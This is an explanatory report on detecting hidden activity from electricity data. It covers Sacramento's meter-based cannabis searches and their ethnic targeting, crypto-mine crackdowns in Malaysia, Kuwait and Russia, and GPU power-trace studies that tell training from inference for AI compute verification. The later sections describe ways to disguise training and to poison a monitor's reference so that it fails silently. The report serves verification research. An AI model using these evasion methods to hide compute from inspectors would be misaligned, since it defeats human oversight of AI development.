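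In May 2020, two deputies told Nguyen that SMUD had reported his home for using too much electricity. They accused him of growing marijuana, and when he asked for a warrant, one put a hand over his holstered gun and threatened to arrest him. According to EFF, SMUD first denied sharing his data, then admitted it. Nguyen says nobody in his home has ever grown cannabis. EFF attributes his high electricity use to a spinal injury.

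The lists also included other people. EFF's *First Amended Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint* describes an elderly woman who always kept her lights on because she felt safer, and customers who were only mining cryptocurrency. An analyst wrote "bit coin?" beside one address on a list from April 2021. The petitioners named other innocent causes of high electricity use, including electric heating, a heated swimming pool, Christmas lights and vegetables growing in a tent. One SMUD analyst admitted using 3,500 kWh at home in a month, more than the threshold police had used since 2019.

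The City argued that this ambiguity was why it did not generally seek a warrant based on electricity use alone. But the evidence suggests that officers added little to the electricity data in the program's busiest years. Reporters at the public radio station CapRadio read more than 40 search warrant applications from 2018 and 2019. Many investigations started from SMUD's lists, and dozens of the applications described very little surveillance afterwards. One described no in-person surveillance. Officers cited security gates, fences and "Beware of Dog" signs as evidence. Several treated metal bars on the front windows as a sign of a grow house, while one argued that growers leave the bars off to avoid attention, so a house could be considered suspicious with or without them.

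The officers mainly added more electricity data to the applications. They included months of SMUD readings from neighbouring houses, where they suspected nothing, to show how much more the suspect used. The comparison confirmed the house's high electricity use, which they already knew about.

### Ethnic targeting

SMUD pointed out in court that a meter reading does not reveal a customer's ethnicity. The evidence that the program singled out Asian residents concerns how people used the readings. EFF alleges that one SMUD analyst left homes in a mostly white neighbourhood out of a search, and that a police officer deleted the non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists before passing it on. An analyst described one suspicious home to the police as "4k, Asian". The police sent their warning letters only in English and Chinese.

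SMUD denied any discriminatory scheme. It questioned the authenticity of a text message in which an analyst pointed out that two customers were Asian, and argued that it had no part in removing names from the list. It also said that a 2017 email exchange began with a tip describing the suspects as Asian, so its analyst was only corroborating the tip. This last defence is not very convincing, because the analyst went on to call it "interesting" that several Asian people had given one of the addresses in credit records, a fact that has nothing to do with electricity.

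CapRadio used a recording and a transcript to confirm another allegation. At a 2019 hearing, a deputy city attorney was questioning an Asian American property manager when she told him there was "a problem with Asian people and grow houses". She apologised and withdrew the question.

EFF's best-known figure, that 86% of the city's fines over two years went to owners with recognisably Asian names, is harder to interpret than the messages. In 2018, federal and state agents seized about 100 Northern California houses that they alleged a China-based crime organisation had paid for, so Asian owners may have been over-represented among real cases. But if officers follow up mainly on Asian names, most of the grow houses they find will have Asian owners, even if most grow houses in the city do not. The fines cannot be used to tell these explanations apart, because the police chose which houses to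 look into.

### How often the tips were right

There appears to be no public count of tips that led to a confirmed grow, so the program's precision (the share of flagged homes that were grow houses) is unknown. Even with that count, dividing it by 33,000 would not give the precision, because SMUD must have reported many homes repeatedly. Its lists for one zip code, 95828, contained 403 addresses in late April 2018 and 369 about a month later.

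The tips certainly led to real growers. The City issued $85 million in fines in 2018 and 2019, which represents about 170,000 plants at $500 for each plant over the legal limit. As evidence that no other method worked, the City also cited an expert's finding that nearly 97% of its investigations into illegal grows began with SMUD's data. But that percentage would be just as high if most of those investigations had found only legal uses of electricity, such as a heated pool.

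The lists from 2020 can be used to estimate how well the monthly threshold worked on its own. The police had been asking for homes above 3,000 kWh a month since the previous October. The table shows how many high users were inside the city and how many remained on the shorter list that SMUD sent back. The shorter list had a column headed "lights", apparently the analysts' estimate of how many lamps each home was running.

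| Search | High users in the city | Left after the pattern check | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2020 | 196 | 93 | 47% |
| September 2020 | 970 | 76 | 8% |

If the pattern check never discarded a real grow, at least half of the high users in spring and more than nine in ten in September were innocent. Air conditioning probably explains the difference, since the September list would have drawn on electricity use in August, when Sacramento is hot. Between spring and September, the number of high users rose fivefold while the number of homes with a suspicious pattern fell slightly.

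On the same assumption, the hourly check made the September list almost 13 times as precise as it was with monthly totals alone. It is still unclear whether most of the final 76 homes contained cannabis grows, because any appliance on a long, regular timer might produce a similar pattern.

The false-alarm rate, by contrast, was certainly low. Sacramento has roughly 190,000 households, so even if all 76 on the list were innocent, the search wrongly flagged only 0.04% of households. A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee that most of the flagged homes were grow houses, because grow houses were rare too. CBS News reported a 2017 city estimate of at most 1,000 grow houses, or about 0.5% of homes.

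The detection rate (the share of real grow houses that the search flagged) is just as uncertain. If 500 grow houses had remained in 2020, a list of 76 could have included at most 15% of them. To measure the rate, the police would have needed to check how many growers found by other means were also on the lists. They had hardly any such growers, because 97% of investigations started from the lists.

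The method may also have become less accurate because it worked. After the city introduced its large fines in 2017, some growers presumably stopped or moved away, and the police lowered the threshold to find the rest. In February 2018 the police received 72 addresses in one zip code. In April 2019 an analyst sent four addresses there and commented that this was "scraping the bottom of the barrel". As real cases become rarer and the threshold falls, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

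Inspecting every high-use home would have shown more clearly how often high use meant a grow house. Several municipalities in British Columbia, including Surrey and Mission, came closer to doing this in the late 2000s, after the province allowed them to obtain the addresses of homes with unusually high consumption. They inspected the homes for fire and electrical hazards, although an appeal court ruled in 2010 against entering without a warrant. Inspectors also counted signs of past growing, such as altered wiring or mould, as evidence of a grow. Such inspections can show how often a high-use home has ever contained a grow, but they overstate how often high use indicates a current one.

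### A raid that found computers

In May 2021 police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit that they thought was a cannabis farm. People had been visiting at all hours, the building had obvious wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat coming from it. Inside, they found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity. In the United States, police need a warrant to scan a home for heat this way, under the Supreme Court's 2001 *Kyllo* decision.

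The evidence had correctly shown a large, hidden electrical load, but the inference about its purpose was wrong. A search for secret computing sites could make the opposite mistake and take a cannabis farm for a computing site. A 24 kW farm like those in Malaga draws about as much power as 20 H100s with their servers and cooling. Hourly readings would usually distinguish the two because cannabis lamps are switched off for part of every day, but a heat image taken while the lamps were on might not.

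### From houses to data centers

The methods would transfer best to very small AI sites in homes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep at most 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Running continuously, these would use 11,500 to 15,000 kWh a month, four to five times Sacramento's final threshold, so a house containing them would have appeared on SMUD's first list. The pattern check would then have removed it, because chips running day and night do not follow a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle. A verifier would need to search for a flat load instead.

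The same 16 chips would be much harder to find in a shop or workshop. Sacramento's search worked as well as it did because most homes use similar amounts of electricity, so the police could compare a suspect's use with that of other homes. Businesses differ far more, and a bakery, a laundry and a cold store on the same street could have completely different loads that are all normal.

Flat loads are also a weaker clue than lamp cycles. Few households have reason to use 16 kW for exactly 12 hours a day, but factories, hospitals and cold stores routinely run around the clock. A verifier looking for AI sites would therefore gain less from hourly readings than the Sacramento police did, and would depend more on other evidence.

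False alarms are easier to handle in a search for larger sites because there are fewer sites to check. A method that flagged 5% of innocent cases would produce about 9,500 false alarms among Sacramento's homes, far more than the police could visit. Among 5,000 industrial sites with loads above 10 megawatts, it would produce 250, and inspectors could check all of them within a year or so. If they recorded what they found at every site, they could also calculate the method's precision (the share of flagged sites that were flagged correctly), which is unknown for Sacramento.

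Rising efficiency will be a bigger problem for AI searches than it was for the police. Sacramento's threshold fell by 60% in about nine years. If chips improve at the rate Scher and Thiergart estimate, a verifier's threshold would have to fall by 90% in about five years, and would soon reach the loads of ordinary businesses.

Even a correct alarm can lead officials to penalize the wrong person. Zuhu Wang, a retired bus driver, rented out a house in Sacramento under a lease that prohibited drug activity, and his tenant grew hundreds of cannabis plants there. The city fined Wang more than $137,000. It later agreed to pay him $45,000, cover $650,000 in legal fees, and warn owners before fining them. Many data centers also rent space or computing time to other companies, so the firm named on the electricity account may not be the one running the model.

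The ethnic targeting is relevant too, because some AI rules depend on nationality. The American remote-access rule applies when the customer has its headquarters in China or certain other countries, so an analyst has a lawful reason to ask who is using a site. The analyst could easily start treating a foreign name as a reason to suspect an ordinary electrical load. One safeguard would be to withhold customers' names from the analysts who choose suspicious loads. Sacramento's police eventually removed names from the list before it reached investigating officers, but SMUD's analysts could still see them.

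## What searches for illegal cryptocurrency mines found

Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI sites more closely than cannabis farms do, because a mine is also a set of computers that tends to run day and night. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines to make trillions of guesses a second at a mathematical puzzle, and they earn coins when a guess is right. They earn nothing from an idle machine, so they have a reason to keep theirs running. A recent machine draws about 3 to 3.5 kW, roughly as much as three H100s with their share of server and cooling power.

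Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so miners gather where it is subsidised or easy to steal. Malaysia, Kuwait and Russia have all searched for them using electricity data, but they enforce different rules. Malaysia pursues miners who steal power. Kuwait treats mining at home as unlawful in itself, and Russian utilities also pursue people who mine at the cheap household rate. These rules affect which data are useful, because some electricity data can reveal only theft.

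### High use and missing electricity

One signal utilities look for is unusually high use at a customer's meter, which Sacramento's police also looked for. A mine's load stays flat around the clock, while a grow house's follows the lamp schedule.

The other signal is electricity that leaves a substation but never appears on a bill. A utility can measure what it sends into a neighbourhood, then subtract what the customers' meters recorded over the same hours. Some of the difference is technical loss, electricity that turns into heat in the wires and transformers. The rest is "non-technical loss", which is mostly theft and faulty meters:

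non-technical loss = electricity supplied − electricity metered − technical loss

Suppose a transformer supplies 200 kW while its customers' meters add up to 150 kW. If the wires lose 8 kW, 42 kW is unaccounted for, enough to run about a dozen mining machines.

The utility has to estimate the technical loss, which changes from hour to hour because it rises with the square of the current. In *Smart Meter Data Analysis for Power Theft Detection*, Nikovski, Wang and colleagues (2013) estimated it from smart meter readings without a detailed map of the network. They report that this gives a highly accurate estimate of theft, but that smart meters take readings too seldom for complete certainty. In the example above, an error of 4 kW in the estimated loss could hide one mining machine but not a dozen.

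A miner who pays for all the electricity adds the same amount to the supply and to the metered total, so nothing goes missing.

| What the operator does | Load on the customer's meter | Missing electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for all the power | High and flat | None |
| Alters the meter | Too low, but sometimes still suspicious | Yes |
| Takes power before it reaches the meter | Normal or none | Yes |
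| Generates its own power | None | None |

High electricity use can reveal a mine even when its meter has been altered. In August 2026, police found 11 mining machines in a garage near Moscow after unusually high consumption prompted a check, although someone had changed the meter to miss part of the use (Ishshuev, 2026, *Mining farm near Zelenograd found by its anomalous electricity use*).

AI operators have much less reason than cryptocurrency miners to steal electricity. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling uses about 10,000 kWh a year, which costs around $1,000 at 10 cents per kWh. The chip alone sold for $25,000 or more when new, so an operator stealing electricity would risk losing the chips to save a few per cent of their price each year. A search for stolen electricity would therefore miss most hidden AI sites. It would mainly help find operators who bypassed the meter to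 avoid leaving a record of their use.

### Malaysia's raids

Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator obtains the power properly and pays taxes, so the authorities mostly look for electricity theft. They seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The deputy home minister told parliament in July 2026 that they had arrested 629 people since 2022, as reported in The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). These figures work out to about 25 machines a raid, which would together draw 75 to 90 kW, and about one arrest for every five raids.

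The energy ministry's count is larger. In The Star's *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms* (2025), the energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), had caught 13,827 premises stealing electricity for mining since 2020. The losses came to 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion), or roughly $80,000 a site. TNB's cases evidently differ from the police raids. TNB detected 2,397 mining-related thefts in 2024 alone, and the authorities logged some 3,000 in 2025 by early October. Those two figures exceed the number of raids in more than four years.

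The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes how the authorities find sites. Drones scan rows of shops and abandoned houses for unexpected heat, police use handheld sensors to detect irregular power use, and residents complain about noise. TNB keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises, which Fadillah called the basis for inspections. TNB is also testing meters on local transformers, which would let it look for missing electricity street by street. The published totals do not separate sites found through meter data from those found by drone or tip-off, so they cannot be used to judge any one method.

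None of these totals includes premises that inspectors visited and cleared. The 13,827 premises may not all have been confirmed cases. The Star reported that TNB had caught them stealing electricity, while DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) described them as establishments "suspected of being illegal crypto mining sites".

Searches can take weeks to find a site. In July 2026 police in Johor seized 71 machines from four rented premises where miners had been taking unmetered power from the lines. The machines had been running for about a month, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). An AI site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run at the European Union's notification threshold in that time.

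As in Sacramento, some of the costs fell on landlords. Malay Mail (2025) reported that in January 2025 around 60 homeowners and shop operators in the state of Perak received bills of 30,000 to 1.2 million ringgit because their tenants had made illegal connections for mining.

In November 2025 a government committee debated whether to recommend banning Bitcoin mining altogether. A ban would make the search harder, because the authorities would also have to find miners who pay for their electricity.

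### Kuwait's before-and-after measurement

Kuwait has already searched for miners who pay for their electricity. In April 2025 its electricity ministry announced that about 100 homes in the Al-Wafrah district had suspicious consumption. According to the Times Kuwait's *Ministry detects cryptocurrency mining activities in 100 homes in Al-Wafra*, the ministry described a constant high load, with no normal variation between day and night or between seasons. Some homes had used more than 100,000 kWh in March, nearly 20 times as much as their neighbours.

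A home that used 100,000 kWh in March drew 134 kW on average, about as much as 100 to 130 H100s. A load that size would stand out on a street of houses but not among ordinary businesses. The threshold for suspicion has to suit the place. If 100,000 kWh was 20 times the norm, an ordinary Al-Wafrah home used about 5,000 kWh a month, well above the 2,800 kWh that made a home suspicious in Sacramento.

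Suspected miners in Kuwait often paid their bills regularly, according to The Times Kuwait's *MEW cuts power supply to crypto mining homes, amid legal crackdown*, so a search for unbilled electricity would have missed them. As a second check, the country's communications regulator traced internet addresses linked to mining. This corroborates a suspicion better than another measure of electricity use would, because a heated swimming pool can also use a lot of electricity but does not connect to a mining network.

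Not every newspaper was as cautious as the ministry. The Times Kuwait reported that the homes were "potentially" mining, but Arab Times presented the same announcement as proof in its headline, *100 Homes in Al-Wafra Caught Using Power for Crypto Mining* (2025). The announcement did not include a count of homes where inspectors had found mining machines.

The legal basis for Kuwait's crackdown was also uncertain. A senior interior ministry officer argued that mining was illegal because the country issues no licence for it, but Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025) reported that Kuwait had no law specifically on mining.

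The ministry reported that the load on Al-Wafrah's main transformer stations fell from 85 MW to 36 MW after the operation, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025). That is a drop of 58%, though Reuters reported the ministry's figure as 55%. The weather was getting hotter, which would normally raise the load, so it cannot explain the fall.

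The flagged homes probably do not account for the whole drop. A hundred homes drawing 134 kW each would add up to 13 MW, about a quarter of the 49 MW that disappeared. To account for all of it, each home would have had to use about 365,000 kWh a month. Either some of the homes used far more than the published figure, or other miners switched off when the raids began. If other miners switched off, the list of 100 missed many sites that the crackdown stopped, at least for a while. The figures cover only the days just after the raids, and miners could have restarted later or moved to another district.

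### Household rates in Irkutsk

Households in Irkutsk, Siberia, pay so little for electricity that mining at home is profitable without theft. In early 2024 they paid 0.99 roubles per kWh, while utilities charged people caught mining 5 roubles per kWh. Russia's deputy energy minister described how home miners are usually caught in ForkLog's *Russia Begins Identifying 'Home' Miners for Liability*. High consumption or a change in grid load raises suspicion, an inspector visits, and the customer then gets a new bill at the business rate or a lawsuit.

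One utility wrongly accused a man of mining because of his high electricity use. Its staff noticed that a garden plot in Irkutsk used far more electricity than nearby homes, and a thermal camera showed heat coming from the property. Inspectors found a still, a fish smoker and a waterlogged house that the owner said he was drying with heat guns. They heard no mining machines, and their original video of the site had disappeared. Irkutsk Segodnya (2024) reported that the court rejected the utility's claim for 150,000 roubles and that a higher court upheld the decision.

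The thermal camera had only confirmed that the load was real, which the utility already knew from the meter.

Another Irkutsk customer gave a similar excuse in court. His electricity use in a 25-square-metre room had risen more than 60-fold, and he said he was making distilled water. ForkLog's *Miner fined 1.5 million rubles in Irkutsk* reports that the judge found against him. Both men were paying customers with extreme consumption, so meter readings could not have distinguished between them.

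Russian utilities also search for missing electricity. In May 2026 the grid company Rosseti Centre (2026) announced that it had found 42 mining machines in an abandoned building in the Bryansk region while inspecting facilities with high losses. The machines had used almost 226,000 kWh without a meter. Running continuously at 3 to 3.5 kW each, they would have taken nine to eleven weeks to use that much. This was about ten times the average of 23,000 kWh across the 1,479 cases of unmetered or uncontracted use that Rosseti Centre and a sister company found in the first half of 2026.

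### How many inspections found nothing

The clearest figure on wasted inspections in Malaysia predates the mining boom. In *Nontechnical loss detection for metered customers in power utility*, Nagi, Yap and colleagues (2010) put TNB's hit rate at 3%, or about one thief found in every 33 visits. They developed a classifier to detect irregularities in customers' past consumption that tend to accompany fraud, and tested it on records from three towns. They projected that using it to choose whom to inspect would raise the hit rate to 60%.

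That would be a great improvement, but a hit rate measures precision, and a utility can raise it by visiting only the most blatant cases, which leaves more thieves undetected. The classifier also looked for theft in general. More recently, Kurbangalieva, Kurbangaliev and colleagues concluded in *Integration of machine learning methods in the electric power sector* (2025) that a neural network could effectively find theft in half-hourly consumption records. Either program would have little to detect at a mine that had always paid its bills, so neither result indicates how well software could recognise computing.

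For one week of inspections around Irkutsk, unusually, there is a count of visits as well as finds. In January 2024 the local grid company made 126 visits, concentrating on two areas where the load was growing fastest. It found 17 cases of illegal electricity use and signs of mining at seven addresses, Irkutsk Segodnya reported, so at least 100 visits found neither. Only 6% of visits found signs of mining, although the company had chosen areas where it expected trouble. The company was checking consumption data throughout these areas, so a search limited to the highest users might have had a higher success rate.

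Cases that reach court are much more reliable. ForkLog's *Irkutsk courts confirm 650 million rubles in damages from crypto mining* reports that the regional utility filed 2,113 lawsuits against suspected miners over five years. It won 1,348, and defendants paid in another 104 before judgment. More than 400 were still pending. Even if the utility lost every other concluded case, it succeeded in about 85% of them. But inspectors had visited and lawyers had chosen which customers to sue, so this rate doesn't show how accurate the initial meter data was on its own.

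### What raid counts leave out

Suppose a search finds D real sites, misses M, and sends inspectors to F innocent premises. Its detection rate is D/(D + M) and its precision is D/(D + F). Raid totals give only D. Malaysia's 13,827 sites would be 90% of the total if the authorities had missed about 1,500, and 10% if they had missed about 125,000. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, told DW that the $1 billion loss was probably a lower bound, because it covers only premises that inspectors found.

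TNB's mining-related theft cases grew from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, which could reflect more mining or a more thorough search.

Measuring a whole district's electricity use can help estimate M. Al-Wafrah's remaining 36 MW would supply about 5,400 ordinary homes using 5,000 kWh a month each. If the district has far fewer homes and no other large customers, some miners were probably still running.

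Comparing two separate searches of the same area would give another estimate of the number of sites. If drones found 200 sites, meter data found 150, and 30 were on both lists, the drones would have found a fifth of the sites known from meter data. If they found the same fraction of all sites, there would be about 1,000, of which the two searches together found 320. The estimate is too low if both methods miss the same sites, which is likely for the best-hidden ones. Malaysia already uses several methods, so it could try this if it recorded which method first led inspectors to each site.

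## Telling training from inference with a probe or counter at the chip

After finding a site, a verifier's next task is to classify the work its chips are doing. A customer meter is little help, because a chip can draw close to its maximum power during either training or inference. The two differ in how power rises and falls from moment to moment, and the difference is clearest at the chip. Three studies in 2026 took measurements there, and each recognised nearly all undisguised training. Their results for disguised training are more mixed, and all the results depend on the verifier being able to trust the sensor.

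### The three phases of a training step

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text, and each round is called a training step. A step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model and measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to calculate the gradients, which are how much a small change to each parameter would change the error. In the optimizer update, it uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Inference needs only forward passes, because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

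The backward pass is the longest phase of a training step. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-PowerTrace* that a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. One of those two carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other produces the gradients for the layer's own parameters. In *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) timed the phases for six language models on a server with four Nvidia A100 chips. The forward pass took 29–34% of the time, the backward pass 58–65%, and the update together with the exchange of data between chips 3–11%.

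The update is short, but it causes the most recognisable change in the current. In the other two phases, the chip's arithmetic units are busy multiplying matrices. During the update, the chip does very little arithmetic on each parameter, but it has to fetch every parameter and its gradient from memory and write the new values back. *NOVAK* (2026), which proposes a faster way to do this, gives the example of a small image model with 102 megabytes of parameters, for which standard software moves about a gigabyte in and out of memory per update. The arithmetic units are idle for much of the update, so the chip draws less current.

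A recording of steady training shows high current with a brief dip at each update. If a step takes one second, the dip lasts at most about a tenth of a second.

Inference can also produce regular power patterns, so a verifier cannot assume that a regular pattern means training. Wang and colleagues recorded 405 inference runs and 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reading each chip's power ten times a second. Inference alternates between reading a prompt (prefill) and writing the answer (decode). During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic and power. During decode, it produces one token at a time for each request and mostly waits for memory, so it draws less power. When many requests start and finish together, the power rises and falls at regular intervals.

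Prefill is harder to tell from training than decode is, because it is the same computation as the forward pass in training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 variants of non-training work on an H100 and found that 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. A verifier who looked only at this ratio would mistake more than a third of the variants for training, so the software has to use the pattern over time.

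### A probe on the cable

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a chip closely related to the H100 but with more memory. The probe is a coil that picks up the current's magnetic field, so it doesn't rely on the chip or its software. It took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

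Of the 930 recordings, 680 came from 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, signal processing and an idle chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp then built a classifier from two random forests, in which hundreds of decision trees vote on each case. The first forest decides whether the work is AI, and if it is, the second decides whether it is training or inference. Both use 30 measurements of the recording's shape, such as how much of the variation falls in each frequency band. None of these depends on how large the current is, so the classifier cannot label work as training just because it draws high power.

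The classifier put 97% of recordings in the right class when tested on models that had not been used to build it. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading kept in every 256, or about 38,000 a second, so the probe could be much slower.

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained only prefill, although a real service also spends much of its time writing answers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, partly filled this gap by rebuilding the classifier from the published recordings and running it on new recordings of a chip writing answers. It did not mistake any of the new recordings for training, but it scored only 91% on the original ones. Kimpson used 25 measurements instead of 30, and a lower speed of 200,000 readings a second. The lower speed probably does not explain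 the whole difference in score, since Gargiulo and Kulp still scored 95% or 96% at similar speeds.

### The chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari's method needs no probe. Their 1,404 runs covered nine Nvidia models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data center chip a generation newer than the H100. Some runs used eight chips at once. Their classifier, also a random forest, told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, a 98.9% detection rate and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. A later section explains what that false-alarm rate means for a site with thousands of chips.

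One reading a second is too slow to follow individual updates. Nvidia's built-in power sensor produces a new value only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), so reading it more often would help only up to a point. The classifier instead used slower patterns, such as how power varied over a 30-second window, how quickly the chip's memory filled at the start, and whether power and memory use moved together. It lost almost no accuracy when Rahman and Tajdari shortened the window to five seconds.

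They also argue that the physics of training helps the verifier. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the text through the model once. An operator can move that energy use around or reduce it by training less, but cannot avoid it. This soundly limits how much training an operator can hide, but it is a weaker test of whether any training took place, because the verifier doesn't know how much text the chip has processed. An hour of inference on a lot of text can use the same energy as an hour of training on less.

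### When the operator disguises the training

Both teams also tried to disguise training as other work, as an operator might. Rahman and Tajdari did this in five rounds, rebuilding the classifier after each round with examples of the latest disguises. This produced 20 families of disguise, and the classifier caught all of them once it had been built with examples from the same family.

A real verifier would also face disguises that nobody had thought of. To imitate this, Rahman and Tajdari tested each family of disguises on a classifier built without it. The average detection rate was 95% for disguises designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. It fell to 43–87% in the hardest cases, where the attacker could study the previous version of the classifier.

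Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, again testing each one on a classifier trained without it. The classifiers detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a second test, which looked for the brief dip at each update, raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. They chose the cutoff for this test so that none of their genuine inference or non-AI recordings would trigger it. The absence of false alarms on those recordings is therefore not evidence that the test would raise few elsewhere.

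Disguising the training also slowed it by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. At those speeds, the run of 10^26 FLOP that would normally take 10,000 H100s about 290 days would take roughly 400 to 950 days. To finish on time, the operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips, which would make the site easier to find. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that a government might make training look like inference by slowing it by only 20%. The measured losses are larger, but two researchers trying four disguises are unlikely to have found the one that slows training least.

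Training that ran on several chips was easier to detect. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of it even when they disguised it, partly because the chips in a shared run must constantly exchange data. This is encouraging because any run large enough to exceed a compute threshold would need many chips.

### Checking declared work instead

A classifier can miss a disguise that was not in the examples it learned from. Scher and Thiergart proposed a check that needs no examples of forbidden work. An inspector gets temporary access to the operator's code, confirms that the chips are running inference on a particular model, and records their power draw at the same time. Afterwards the inspector only has to confirm that the power draw stays close to the recording. Kimpson, who calls this a signature check, found no earlier test of it with a sensor outside the chip, so ran one on an H200.

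The declared work was inference with a small language model (168 million parameters): reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle in between. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current during this work, ordinary training and five kinds of disguised training, but fitted the software only to recordings of the declared work. The software, an isolation forest, makes random cuts through the data until each five-second window is separated from the rest. An unusual window takes fewer cuts to separate, so the number of cuts measures how unusual it is.

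Kimpson then used a second set of recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 95% of the windows in those recordings scored below. The monitor flags any window above the threshold, and an alarm starts when it has flagged three of the last five windows.

With complete recordings of the declared work, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every kind of disguised training. Kimpson also ran it continuously on recordings from a separate day, in which training was hidden inside inference 188 times, for between five seconds and four minutes each time. An alarm was active during or just after every episode, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began, and Kimpson counted those as caught.

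The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, but a monitor that raises none in T hours could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/T an hour (at 95% confidence), which here is about six an hour. To show that a busy chip would cause less than one false alarm a day, Kimpson would need about three days of busy recordings with no false alarms.

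The margin was also small. Hidden training scored 0.66 to 0.71 against a threshold of 0.63, and a few windows of declared work scored as high as 0.68.

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Probe on the power cable | Chip's own counters | Probe on the power cable |
| Readings per second | 10 million | 1 | 200,000 |
| Chips | One H200 | Nine Nvidia models | One H200 |
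| Examples used to build the software | Training, inference, non-AI work | Training, inference, non-AI work | Declared work only |
| Undisguised work | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy | All training flagged |
| Hardest disguise tested | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with the second test | 43–87% detected | All flagged |

The bottom row does not show that the signature check is the best method, because Kimpson's recordings did not include the disguise that most reduced detection in the other two studies. A classifier that Kimpson built from examples of training on the same H200 also did almost as well as the signature check. The classifier caught every window of most disguises, and 76% of windows in its worst run. Its false-alarm rate while the chip was writing answers was 1.5%, compared with 0.6% for the signature check.

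The classifiers did much worse when their examples came from elsewhere. Kimpson built two from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. The one built without examples of disguise completely missed the hardest of Kimpson's disguised runs. The other caught that run but also flagged every window of prefill as training. A verifier could not have predicted either result from the original recordings.

An alarm from the classifier means that the chip's activity resembles training, while an alarm from the signature check means only that the chip is doing something its operator did not declare. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared non-AI work, which the classifier correctly did not flag. The check therefore suits an agreement under which operators must declare everything they run. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors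 to ask questions but does not establish a violation.

Declaring everything could be a heavy burden. Kimpson's operator ran one small model, while a commercial service may run dozens under changing demand. The inspector would need recordings of each kind of work, and Kimpson did not test how the number of recordings would grow.

A similar method could check a claim that a chip is training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes software built only from recordings of Llama models being trained. The software classified the training of Qwen models as similar to those recordings, and inference and the training of an image model as clearly different. The training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary between similar and different. This test also used a single chip.

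### Loud and silent failures

A signature check compares everything else with a reference, which is a set of recordings of declared work, so its reliability depends on that reference. Kimpson found that a bad reference can make the monitor raise alarms during declared work, in which case the verifier can tell that something is wrong. It can also make the monitor miss hidden training without raising any extra alarms.

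Leaving a declared workload out of the monitor's reference usually causes a failure that an inspector would notice. When Kimpson's reference included only answer-writing, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

The same omission can go unnoticed when it affects only one of the reference's two parts, the recordings the software learns from and the recordings that set the threshold. If the software learns only from answer-writing but the threshold recordings also include an idle chip, the idle windows score as very unusual, and the threshold has to rise until most of them fall below it. In Kimpson's test, the threshold rose from 0.57 to 0.79, above the scores of the hidden training, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes without raising a false alarm.

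An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running training while the inspector is recording. The threshold is set so that 5% of the windows lie above it, so it rises to the level of training once training makes up about 5% of the threshold recordings. In Kimpson's test, this hid the hardest disguised run completely. When training made up 7% of the recordings in the other part of the reference, the monitor no longer flagged any ordinary training of the same kind.

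The verifier therefore has to control how the reference is made. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and make sure the operator cannot train during it. They should also record on several days, because a reference taken from about four minutes of one run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of that run. Inspectors who verify nuclear warheads by comparing them with a template must similarly first establish that the template is a real warhead.

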